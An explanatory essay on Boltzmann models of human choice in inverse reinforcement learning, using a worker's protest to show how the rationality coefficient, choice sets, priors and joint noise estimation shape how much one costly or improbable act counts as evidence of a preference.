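# Boltzmann models of human choice and the discounting of improbable or costly acts

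## How a machine infers preferences from choices

A Boltzmann model of choice is a formula for how likely a person is to take each of several options, given how much they value each one. It assumes that people usually take the better option and sometimes, by chance, a worse one. Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly use the formula in reverse, to infer what a person probably wants from what they did.

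Suppose an employer orders a change of shifts and a worker protests instead of complying. An observer, who may be a manager, a researcher or a computer program, could conclude that the worker has a grievance about the order, or that the worker misjudged the situation and would, by their own standards, have done better to comply. To decide between these explanations, the observer has to know how common such grievances are, how often workers with a grievance protest despite the drawbacks, and how often workers without one protest anyway. A Boltzmann model supplies the last two figures.

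The observer is trying to infer the worker's reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or act a number for how much a person values it. The number is the reward, which economists call utility. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and a program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

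If we assume that people always choose optimally, a worker's protest proves that the worker prefers protesting, and there is nothing left to infer. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this assumption to the economists' principle of revealed preference. They object that weak will, inconsistent preferences over time and poor foresight lead people to make choices they themselves admit are bad.

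Even optimal behaviour fits many reward functions. For example, any behaviour is optimal under a function that gives every outcome zero. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give a less trivial example, in which a person keeps returning to one place from which chance may carry them to either of two others. The person would behave the same way whichever of the three places they valued. Ramachandran and Amir therefore assigned a probability to every candidate reward function instead of looking for a single answer.

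They revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule. The observer begins with a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the act. The observer then multiplies each prior by the probability that a person of that kind would act as this person did, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(hypothesis | act) ∝ P(act | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

Suppose two hypotheses start at 50% each, and the act has a probability of 90% under the first and 30% under the second. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the first hypothesis rises to 75%. For a series of acts, Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of the individual acts. They justify this by assuming that the person's pattern of behaviour does not change with time or with what happened earlier.

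### The formula and the rationality coefficient

Bayes' rule needs P(act | hypothesis), and this is what the Boltzmann model provides:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′))

Here a is the act in question and U(a) is its utility to the person. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so its value is always positive and grows by the same factor with each added unit of utility. The sum in the denominator runs over every option a′ in the choice set, which is all the options the model assumes the person was choosing among, including a. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient, β, determines how reliably the person takes the better option.

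Suppose a person chooses between two options worth 3 and 1 to them. With β = 0, both exponentials equal 1 and each option has a probability of 50%, so the choice gives no information about what the person values. With β = 1, the exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, and the person takes the better option 88% of the time. With β = 10, the odds in favour of the better option are about 485 million to one. As β grows without limit, the worse option's probability goes to zero, and the model becomes the older one in which people never err.

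The probabilities in this formula depend only on differences in utility, so options worth 103 and 101 have the same probabilities as options worth 3 and 1. As long as β is finite, every option has a probability above zero. However bad an act looks under some hypothesis about the person, the model therefore allows that the person did it by mistake.

The size of β is meaningful only once the scale of the utilities is fixed. Multiplying every utility by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that any claim about the right value of β is empty without a fixed reward scale. Yet researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or choose one value by rule of thumb for every kind of behaviour, according to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on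 Learning Rewards*. Experiments have since measured the harm this practice causes.

### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the rule its classic justification in 1959. His choice axiom, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If somebody chooses tea over coffee three times out of four, the odds stay at three to one when juice is added, though the person may choose each of them less often. The Boltzmann formula has this property because the denominator, the only place where the other options appear, cancels when one probability is divided by another.

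Economists know the formula as the logit model. Daniel McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on psychological work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to make it usable with real data. The Nobel Prize organisation's profile, *Daniel L. McFadden*, credits his work with helping to predict the use of public transport. In McFadden's account, the probabilities come from a spread of tastes across the population. As the cost of an option rises, more people reach the point where they switch to something else. On this reading, a commuter who makes a rare choice has unusual tastes and has not made a mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same mathematics but usually treats the spread as error by one person, and an analyst cannot tell from the formula which interpretation is correct.

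Artificial intelligence researchers arrived at the rule in several ways at nearly the same time. Ramachandran and Amir assumed an exponential form because it made better actions more likely and was easy to work with. They wrote α for the coefficient and described it as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. For U they used an action's long-run value, assuming the person acts as well as possible afterwards.

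In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the Boltzmann formula from the principle of maximum entropy. They described each route a driver takes by features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and looked for a probability distribution over routes that reproduces the drivers' average features. Of the many distributions that do, they picked the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread, because any other would assume preferences for which the averages give no evidence. That distribution is the Boltzmann one. They recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the model to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested its predictions on the rest. The route the model ranked most likely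 shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The model therefore does reasonably well on routine choices that professionals make many times a day, but this test doesn't show whether it does as well on an act that requires great sacrifice and that a person may perform only once in a lifetime.

Pitis offers the most recent derivation, and it helps to see which assumption does what. He requires that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, and that a better option always has a higher probability than a worse one. Write ψ(d) for the odds in favour of an option that is better by d. Now take three options, where the first beats the second by d₁ and the second beats the third by d₂. The odds of the first against the third must equal the product of the odds at each step, so

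ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

The only increasing functions that turn addition into multiplication are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β, which is the Boltzmann rule. Pitis credits this step to Luce. He adds an axiom of his own about how much value a choice loses when one option disappears, and derives from it how an agent should value having a choice at all. He calls that axiom a strong assumption.

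The proof needs at least three options. With only two, there is no second step to multiply by, and any rule under which the probability of choosing an option rises with its advantage in value meets Pitis's requirements for choice probabilities. Using the Boltzmann rule for a yes-or-no act, such as a worker's choice to comply or protest, is therefore a convention. An analyst could replace the exponential with a curve that falls more slowly, making protests by contented workers less rare, and still meet those requirements.

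Luce wanted to model human choice, but Pitis states that he uses the axioms prescriptively, to say how an artificial agent ought to choose, so the theorem does not describe people. An engineer may have good reason to build a robot that chooses this way, but that is not evidence that workers decide about protests this way.

People probably violate independence when options resemble one another, as the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. The standard illustration is a red bus and a blue bus. The Boltzmann formula satisfies independence even where sensible choice does not, so Cundy and Filan are mistaken when they cite Debreu for the view that the model violates it. Pitis gives the example of a language model with eleven equally good candidate replies, ten of which paraphrase each other. The Boltzmann rule gives the ten paraphrases a total probability of about 91% and the one distinct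 reply about 9%. Similarly, if the worker finds complying and protesting equally attractive, each has a probability of 50%. If the observer lists four equally attractive forms of protest as separate options, the total probability of protest rises to 80%, although nothing about the worker has changed.

### Choice sets and acts of refusal

The choice set is therefore part of the model, and for most human behaviour nobody writes it down. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general method for interpreting behaviour towards a robot around this set. The analyst first states which options the person was choosing among, then which course of action by the robot each option stands for. The second step is necessary because a shove or a button press has no reward of its own. The Boltzmann formula can then be applied unchanged.

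| What the person does | Options the model assumes | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every course the person could have shown | That course itself |
| Compares two courses | The two on display | The course the person picks |
| Pushes the robot's arm to correct it | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
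| Switches the robot off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Halting where it is, or carrying on as planned |

The last row is the closest to refusal. A person who hits the switch could have let the robot continue, so the probability of the act is exp(β × reward of halting) divided by the sum of that term and exp(β × reward of carrying on). A single stop is therefore evidence that what the robot was about to do had low value. A protest has the same structure, since the worker interrupts a course that someone else set when they could have let it run. Jeon and colleagues wrote about robots, and extending their model to a workplace adds the assumption that the worker weighed only these two options.

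That assumption can fail in several ways. Jeon and colleagues warn that the analyst never observes an implicit choice set and may get it wrong. Specialists also model the same act differently. Jeon and colleagues treat a stop as a choice between two options, while Ghosal and colleagues treat an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have ended the robot's run. Ziebart and colleagues show how much such decisions can change the predicted probabilities. They imagine three equally good routes from one point to another, where two of the routes share their first stretch of road. Each route has a probability of one third if drivers choose among whole routes, but if they choose at each junction, the separate route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each.

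People also overlook options. Cundy and Filan describe somebody who crosses a city by taxi after considering only a taxi and walking, when borrowing a friend's bicycle would have been quicker. An observer who includes the bicycle in the choice set will wrongly infer that the person likes riding in taxis. Similarly, if a worker complies because protest never crossed their mind, their compliance doesn't show whether they have a grievance. The analyst also loses information by leaving out an option that the person did consider. Jeon and colleagues note that a person who switches a robot off has also decided against merely correcting it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough. A worker who protests in public may likewise have decided against a private complaint, and that information is lost in a model with only two options.

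### The running example

For the worker, then, let the choice set contain complying and protesting and nothing else. Complying has utility 0. Protesting has utility v − c, where v is the strength of the grievance, or what the protest is worth to the worker before counting its price, and c is that price in lost wages, risk or trouble. Since exp(0) = 1, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(protest) = exp(β(v − c)) / (1 + exp(β(v − c)))

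The observer considers two hypotheses, that the worker has no grievance (v = 0) and that the worker has a grievance of strength 6 (v = 6). Before seeing anything, it assigns a probability of 1% to the grievance and 99% to its absence. These two make up its whole hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it can consider, so it cannot represent a worker who protests for some third reason.

If v = 0, protesting is worth −c, so a protest is an error at any positive cost. If v = 6, protesting is worth 6 − c, so it is the better option while the cost is below 6. Above 6, even the aggrieved worker would do better to keep quiet, and a protest is an error under both hypotheses. The cost c and the coefficient β are still unspecified. The observer now sees one protest and has to revise the 1%.

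## How much one improbable choice counts as evidence

An act's weight as evidence between two hypotheses is its likelihood ratio, which is the act's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Each probability measures how surprising the act would be if that hypothesis were true. Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio, so the separate probabilities matter only through it. An observer who gives a single protest little attention because protests are rare, on the grounds that rare acts are usually flukes, confuses the act's probability with its weight as evidence.

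The exact second at which the worker clocks in is very improbable, but it is about equally improbable whether or not the worker has a grievance, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the observer learns almost nothing. An act with a probability of one in a thousand under one hypothesis and one in a million under the other is also improbable, but observing it multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by a thousand.

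Even preschool children seem to use improbable choices as evidence. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites work by Kushnir and colleagues in which they inferred people's preferences from choices that departed from random sampling. Suppose somebody takes five red sweets in a row from a large jar in which one sweet in five is red. Blind picking would produce this about three times in ten thousand, so the natural conclusion is that the person likes red sweets. *The Child as Econometrician* models how a child could draw this kind of conclusion by applying Bayes' rule to an exponential choice rule like the Boltzmann formula.

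### The likelihood ratio in a Boltzmann model

Write U₁ and U₂ for the person's utilities under two hypotheses, and Z₁ and Z₂ for the sums in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. The probability of act a is exp(βU₁(a)) / Z₁ under one hypothesis and exp(βU₂(a)) / Z₂ under the other. Dividing the latter by the former and taking natural logarithms gives

log ratio = β[U₂(a) − U₁(a)] − [log Z₂ − log Z₁]

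A positive result favours hypothesis 2, a negative result favours hypothesis 1, and zero favours neither. The first bracket is the extra utility the act has under hypothesis 2. The second bracket corrects for the rest of the choice set. For example, if every option had 5 more units of utility under hypothesis 2, the two brackets would cancel and the act would not be evidence for either hypothesis.

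As β approaches 0, the first term also approaches 0 because it is proportional to β. Every exponential in Z₁ and Z₂ approaches 1, so both sums approach the number of options and their logarithms cancel. The ratio therefore approaches 1 however much the utilities differ.

Now let the worker's protest cost 4. At β = 1, a worker with no grievance protests with probability 0.018, and a worker with a grievance of strength 6 protests with probability 0.881. The second probability is 49 times the first, so the prior odds of 1 to 99 become 49 to 99, and the observer's belief in the grievance rises from 1% to 33%. At β = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.401 and 0.550. Their ratio is only 1.37, so the observer's belief rises from 1% to only 1.4%.

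So a protest counts for almost nothing as evidence only if protests are common. An observer who dismisses a protest as noise because β is 0.1 has to accept, in this two-option model, that contented workers protest on 40% of days, which is hard to believe in a workplace where protests almost never happen.

β matters only relative to the scale of the utilities, so β = 0.1 gives the same figures as β = 1 with a grievance of 0.6 and a cost of 0.4. Setting β low therefore has the same effect as assuming the worker has little at stake.

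People differ widely in how reliably they choose. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the true difference each time and could fit the equivalent of β for each participant, which ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If an observer wants to know whether the chosen bar was one step better or one step worse than the other, a single choice by the least reliable participant gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and one by the most reliable gives about 15.

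Xing also shows that when β is small, the average information in a choice shrinks with the square of β. Suppose two options differ in utility by 3, and an observer who knows β wants to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. The observer needs to see at least 36 choices at β = 0.1 and at least 3,600 at β = 0.01.

### Making the protest rarer

The observer can make the protest less probable without changing β by adding options to the model. Suppose the worker could also have done 98 other things during the shift, each worth 0 whether or not the worker has a grievance. At β = 1, the probability of protest falls to 0.0002 for the contented worker and 0.069 for the aggrieved one. The protest is improbable even for a worker with a strong grievance, but the ratio of the two probabilities rises from 49 to about 375, and belief in the grievance reaches 79%.

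The second bracket of the formula explains this. With two options, the protest makes up most of Z₂, so the correction for the rest of the choice set is large. With 100 options, Z₁ is 99.0 and Z₂ is 106.4, so their logarithms almost cancel and the ratio approaches exp(βv), which is 403. An aggrieved worker with two options is already close to certain to protest, and because a probability cannot exceed 1, the ratio stays well below 403.

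This result depends on the extra options being equally attractive to both kinds of worker. If the observer instead adds 98 more forms of protest, each worth v − c, the original protest has probabilities of 0.0065 and 0.0101, and the ratio drops to 1.55. With 99 ways to protest and one way to comply, even a contented worker would protest in some form 64% of the time. If the 99 forms are one act under different descriptions, the observer has weakened the evidence just by relabelling the act, which is the red-bus problem again.

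| Case | P(protest), no grievance | P(protest), grievance of 6 | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the grievance, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, cost 4, two options | 0.018 | 0.881 | 49 | 33% |
| β = 0.1, cost 4, two options | 0.401 | 0.550 | 1.37 | 1.4% |
| β = 1, cost 4, plus 98 neutral options | 0.0002 | 0.069 | 375 | 79% |
| β = 0.1, cost 4, plus 98 neutral options | 0.007 | 0.012 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
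| β = 1, cost 4, plus 98 forms of protest | 0.0065 | 0.0101 | 1.55 | 1.5% |
| β = 1, cost 8, two options | 0.0003 | 0.119 | 355 | 78% |

People who dismiss rare protests are probably thinking of the case in the fourth row. There, the protest is rare because the worker had many alternatives, and it is weak evidence because β is low.

Cost has a similar effect to the neutral options. At β = 1, a protest that costs nothing gives a ratio of about 2. The ratio rises to 49 at a cost of 4 and about 355 at a cost of 8. At a cost of 8, even the aggrieved worker loses 2 by protesting, so the act is an error under both hypotheses. It is still strong evidence of a grievance, because a worker without one would lose much more by protesting.

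The weight a Boltzmann model gives to one improbable choice comes from its assumption that large errors are exponentially rarer than small ones. Not every system makes this assumption. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero even when one clip is far better than the other.

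If the observer assumes the same 10% chance that the worker acts at random, every worker's probability of protesting stays between 5% and 95%, so no single act can have a ratio above 19. Beyond a certain point, a higher cost also weakens the evidence. The ratio is about 13 at a cost of 4 but about 3 at a cost of 8, because the higher cost cuts the aggrieved worker's probability of protesting from 84% to 16%, while random acting keeps the contented worker's from falling below 5%.

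The right error model depends on the act. Christiano and colleagues' raters watched clips of one or two seconds and answered in three to five seconds, and anyone can press the wrong button at that pace. Few people spend a morning on a picket line because they weren't paying attention. A constant error rate of 10% therefore seems too high for a planned and demanding act, although the true rate is unlikely to be zero.

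Large ratios also call for caution because they depend on very small probabilities. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which two models learn a preference of about 99% slightly differently, one as 99.99% and the other as 98.01%. Given the same second preference, one model then predicts a third preference at over 95% and the other at 50%. Similarly, in the worker's case with the 98 neutral options, the ratio falls from 375 to 69 if contented workers actually protest once in a thousand shifts instead of about once in five thousand. An observer would need records of thousands of shifts by contented workers to tell these rates apart.

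### The most that one act can show

There is a limit to how strongly one protest can count against the hypothesis of no grievance. However strong a grievance the observer imagines, the probability of protest under it cannot exceed 1. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability that a contented worker protests:

largest possible ratio = 1 / P(protest | v = 0) = 1 + exp(βc)

At β = 1 and a cost of 4, this ceiling is 55.6, so the ratio of 49 is close to it. Ghosal and colleagues write the probability of any choice in a form that extends the result to larger choice sets. The probability is 1 divided by a total, which is 1 plus the sum of exp(β × (value of the passed-over option − value of the chosen one)) over all the options the person passed over. This total is the ceiling, and with the 98 neutral options it is about 5,400.

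A low β lowers the ceiling sharply. At β = 0.1 and a cost of 4, the ceiling is 2.5, so one protest cannot raise belief from 1% to more than about 2.5%, even if the rival hypothesis is a grievance of unlimited strength. A higher cost raises the ceiling again, since the formula depends only on the product βc. But once the observer has fixed the rival hypothesis, the ratio must also stay below exp(βv), which is 1.8 for a grievance of 6 at β = 0.1. This second limit doesn't depend on cost, so if the worst grievance the observer can imagine is mild, no sacrifice by the worker will count for much.

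The same mathematics limits what one protest can show about the strength of a grievance. At β = 1 and a cost of 4, a worker with a grievance of 6 protests with probability 0.881, and one with a grievance of 12 with probability 0.9997. The ratio is 1.13, so the protest hardly distinguishes the two grievances. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* makes the general point that a person would choose one option over another whether they found it twice or ten times as valuable. A protest at a higher cost would distinguish these two grievances better. At a cost of 12, the probabilities are 0.0025 and 0.5, a ratio of about 200.

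Xing measured this gap in bits for the judgements about rotated bars. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. The time a person took to answer carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people answered faster when it was large. These were judgements of angle, not of value, so the figures do not transfer to a workplace. They do suggest that an observer should look beyond the choice itself to learn how much something matters to a person.

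### How ordinary compliance outweighs dissent

So far the observer has seen only a single protest. In practice, the observer also sees the days when the worker complies, and under the model those days are evidence too. At β = 1 and a cost of 4, a contented worker complies with probability 0.982 and an aggrieved one with probability 0.119, so each day of compliance counts 8.2 to 1 in favour of "no grievance". Two such days count 68 to 1, which outweighs the protest's 49 to 1. If the worker protests on Monday and complies on Tuesday and Wednesday, the observer ends up slightly less inclined to believe in a grievance than before the week began.

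Protest and compliance balance as evidence when the worker protests on about 35% of days. Below that rate, each further week strengthens the case that the worker has no grievance. Over a month of twenty working days, one protest and nineteen days of compliance favour "no grievance" by about five million billion to one.

The arithmetic is correct. Under the model, an aggrieved worker protests on 88% of days, or between seventeen and eighteen times in twenty days. A contented worker has a 25% chance of protesting exactly once in that time, by mistake. If these were the only two kinds of worker, someone who protested exactly once would almost certainly be contented.

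Few aggrieved people behave like the worker in the model. They may protest once because once is enough to make the point, or because they can't afford to lose a second day's wages. Multiplying the probabilities for each day assumes that the worker decides afresh each morning, with the same stakes and no memory of the day before. That assumption would be reasonable if protesting meant ticking a box on a daily form, but it isn't reasonable for a walkout.

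Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, criticise the same assumption. They imagine a person who walks to work by a slower route four days in a row. If the observer knows that the person wants to arrive quickly, the ordinary Boltzmann model still predicts the fastest route on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones once the reward function is known. They suppose instead that a person chooses a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, with a probability that rises exponentially with the policy's expected reward. Past behaviour then helps to predict future behaviour.

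They tested this on *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, and their model predicted real players' actions far more accurately than the ordinary one did. The researchers gave the model the players' reward function, so the experiment did not test whether the approach also improves the inference of unknown rewards, as they hoped it would. The worker's nineteen days of compliance may similarly reflect one decision that the worker then kept to out of habit. If so, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to nineteen.

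Whether the evidence supports the grievance can depend on what the observer counts as one choice. Suppose the observer treats the month as a single choice between never protesting and protesting once, with the same utilities as before. The record of one protest then counts 49 to 1 in favour of the grievance, or 3.7 to 1 if the observer lists the twenty possible dates of the protest as separate options. Under the earlier description of the worker's choices, the same record counted five million billion to one against the grievance.

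Another fix keeps the daily choices but adds a default. In Xing's model, the log odds of an act are β times the difference in utility, plus a separate term for habit, salience or the order of the options. Pitis describes a closely related variant, common in language model training, that multiplies each option's exponential in the Boltzmann formula by that option's probability under a reference policy.

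Suppose the worker's default favours compliance by 20 to 1 when both options are equally good. The probability of protest falls to 0.0009 without a grievance and 0.27 with one. A protest now counts 295 to 1 for the grievance and a day of compliance only 1.4 to 1 against it, so it takes more than eighteen days of compliance, rather than two, to cancel one protest. Raising the cost of protest has a similar effect. With no default and a cost of 8, one protest outweighs 46 days of compliance, because even aggrieved workers nearly always comply.

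The observer cannot infer the worker's default from behaviour alone. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone do not separate reward, attention and defaults, so a long record of compliance fits both a contented worker and an aggrieved one with a strong habit of obedience. Separating them takes other evidence, such as an anonymous survey that workers can answer without risk. Until the observer has such evidence, the figure of 8.2 to 1 per day depends more on the assumption that aggrieved workers nearly always protest than on anything about this worker.

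### A strong prior combined with a low β

When β is low, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the observer's beliefs change little. An observer who starts with a strong prior in favour of present arrangements, such as the 99% probability that the worker has no grievance, will therefore still favour them after almost any protest.

At β = 1, two protests are enough to raise belief in the grievance from 1% to over 50%. At β = 0.1, it takes fifteen in a row. If the observer starts at 0.01%, it takes three protests at β = 1 and thirty in a row at β = 0.1. Even an aggrieved worker would be unlikely to protest fifteen times in a row at β = 0.1. With the mix of protest and compliance the model predicts for such a worker, the evidence would take roughly a hundred working days to offset the 1% prior.

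A strong prior can be justified, and 1% is the right starting point if reliable surveys show that one worker in a hundred has this kind of grievance. But if an observer starts there, assumes a low β, and then reports that the protest changed nothing, the report mostly restates the prior. These calculations also treat β as known, but an observer would usually have to estimate it, and a record covering many workers raises further problems.

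A strong prior against grievances and a strong default of compliance are easy to confuse, because protests are rare in both cases and their rarity alone does not show which one applies. The two have opposite effects on how an observer should interpret a protest. If few workers have grievances, the observer should need more evidence before believing that a worker has one. If many workers have grievances but few act on them, a protest is stronger evidence of a grievance, and daily compliance is weaker evidence against one.

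A low β weakens the evidence from both protest and compliance. At β = 0.1, one protest counts 1.37 to 1 for the grievance and one day of compliance counts 1.33 to 1 against it. An observer who assigns different values of β to different acts weakens the evidence from some acts more than from others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this deliberately in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of a language model's answers. A second language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias produced each comparison, and the higher the estimate, the closer β is set to zero.

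They tested the method on questions designed to provoke known biases, with labels that by default favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They report that the resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment. Their estimate of β depends on the person's answer as well as the question, so two people who face the same question can receive different values.

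This is defensible where one answer is known to be better, as it was in these tests, but there is no known better answer against which to judge a protest. Suppose an observer judges protests irrational and gives them β = 0.1, while compliance keeps β = 1. One day of compliance, at 8.2 to 1, is then stronger evidence than six protests at 1.37 to 1 each. The two values also cannot belong to one model of the worker, because a contented worker's probabilities of protesting and complying would add up to 1.38 instead of 1.

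## Estimating the noise level and the preference together

An observer rarely knows β in advance and usually has to estimate it from the same behaviour used to infer the reward function. This is called joint inference. A surprising act may then mean that the person values the act more, or chooses less reliably, than the observer thought.

To weigh these explanations, the observer assigns a prior probability to every combination of reward function and β, then applies Bayes' rule. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this for a robot arm, although they interpret β as a sign of how well the robot's hypotheses explain a person's behavior.

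Suppose the worker's β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1, whether or not the worker has a grievance. The protest costs 4, and the prior probability of a grievance of strength 6 is still 1%.

| Combination | Prior | P(protest) | Probability after one protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grievance, β = 1 | 49.5% | 0.018 | 4.15% |
| No grievance, β = 0.1 | 49.5% | 0.401 | 92.52% |
| Grievance, β = 1 | 0.5% | 0.881 | 2.05% |
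| Grievance, β = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.550 | 1.28% |

A contented worker protests with probability 0.210 and an aggrieved one with probability 0.715, averaged over the two values of β. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.4, compared with 49 when the observer knew that β was 1. After a protest, the observer's probability that the worker is aggrieved rises from 1% to only 3.3%, while the probability that the worker is noisy (β = 0.1) rises from 50% to 94%.

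Probability theorists call this pattern explaining away. When two independent causes can produce the same effect and we observe that effect, evidence for one cause lowers the probability of the other. For example, wet grass suggests that it rained, but less so once we learn that somebody left the sprinkler on. If the observer of the protest learns from another source that the worker's β is 0.1, belief in the grievance falls from 3.3% to 1.4%. If the observer learns that β is 1, it rises to 33%. Likewise, if a confidential survey establishes that the worker has a grievance, belief that the worker is noisy falls from 94% to 38%.

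The combined ratio of 3.4 is much closer to 1.37, the ratio at β = 0.1, than to 49, the ratio at β = 1. It is an average of the two, weighted by the share of contented workers' protests that occur at each β. A contented worker protests about 22 times as often at β = 0.1 as at β = 1, so 1.37 gets 96% of the weight.

### Why a higher cost can weaken the evidence

A costlier protest was stronger evidence of a grievance when β was fixed at 1, but when β is uncertain, this holds only up to some level of cost.

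| Cost of the protest | Ratio if β is known to be 1 | Ratio if β may be 0.1 or 1 | Belief in the grievance | Belief that β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 2.7% | 78% |
| 4 | 49 | 3.4 | 3.3% | 94% |
| 6 | 202 | 2.8 | 2.8% | 98% |
| 8 | 355 | 1.8 | 1.8% | 99.5% |

The ratio peaks at a cost of about 4 and then falls. At a cost of 8, even an aggrieved worker loses 2 by protesting, so with or without a grievance, a reliable worker would seldom protest, while a noisy worker would do so fairly often. A protest is therefore strong evidence that the worker is noisy, and a noisy worker's protest reveals little about what they want. An observer who reasons this way will take a worker less seriously for risking a great deal than for risking a moderate amount.

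This reversal requires the observer to infer the noise level and to have no hypothesis under which the act is worth its cost. If β is fixed at 1, the ratio keeps rising. If the observer replaces the grievance of 6 with one of 12, the ratio rises from 4.0 at a cost of 4 to 5.1 at a cost of 8. The second condition is slightly too strict, because with the grievance of 6 the ratio begins to fall before the cost reaches 6. It falls fastest as the act stops being worthwhile.

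A stronger grievance removes the reversal, but the protest remains weaker evidence than it was originally. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability that a contented worker protests, and a noisy contented worker protests often. At a cost of 4, this ceiling falls from 55.6 to 4.8 once the observer allows that β may be 0.1. One protest then cannot raise the observer's belief in a grievance above about 4.6%, however strong the grievance is.

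### How repetition restores the evidence

Noise becomes a less plausible explanation when the same worker keeps protesting. At a cost of 4, two protests by one person have a combined likelihood ratio of 6.7. Five have a ratio of about 56, which is close to the ratio for a single protest when the observer knew that β was 1. A contented worker with β = 0.1 has only a 1% chance of protesting five times in a row, while an aggrieved worker with β = 1 has a 53% chance. The observer's belief that the worker is noisy rises to 95% after the second protest, then falls to 67% after the fifth and below 5% after the tenth, when belief in the grievance reaches 96%.

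This works much less well for very costly acts. At a cost of 8, five protests in a row have a likelihood ratio of only 6.5, because an aggrieved worker with β = 1 would almost never make five such errors. Each further protest multiplies the odds by about 1.45, so it takes thirteen in all to bring the probability of a grievance above 50%, to about 56%. By then the observer would be almost sure that the worker is noisy. Few workers could protest thirteen times at that cost, and one who loses their job over the first protest cannot make a second. A high cost therefore makes a single protest weaker evidence, and also makes it unlikely that the worker will protest often enough to make up for that.

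Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method. When a person wants something that the robot has no hypothesis for, the robot may still explain the person's input fairly well and attribute the rest to slight noise. They think only much more human input can correct this.

### Behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality

The example so far makes the observer's task much easier by fixing the scale of the utilities, allowing only two values of β and excluding every other kind of error. Without a fixed scale, joint inference would fail even within the Boltzmann model, because multiplying every utility by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that nobody can identify β without calibrating it on a task where the person's reward function is known.

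Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how people err. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. For example, one planner always picks the best option, and another always picks the worst. They suppose that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation could help. The observer must then find the right planner and reward function among all the pairs that reproduce this behaviour.

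Their first result is that every reward function belongs to some such pair, because any reward function can be combined with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour. The worker's complete record of protest and compliance is therefore consistent with every preference.

The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe is worse than the familiar ones in inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a familiar one that remains even when the observer knows the noise model exactly. Suppose we add a bonus to the reward in each situation and subtract the discounted bonus of the situation that follows. Over a whole course of action, everything but the first bonus cancels, so the person behaves as before and the observer cannot detect the change. The person's best course of action is also the same, so an assistant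 that acts on the altered reward function in the same setting does no harm. In Armstrong and Mindermann's case, the candidates include reward functions under which opposite actions are best. They cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how much damage this could do. Whatever an assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

A planner that ignores what the person wants looks contrived, so the obvious reply is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward function. They then construct three such pairs that can reproduce any behaviour.

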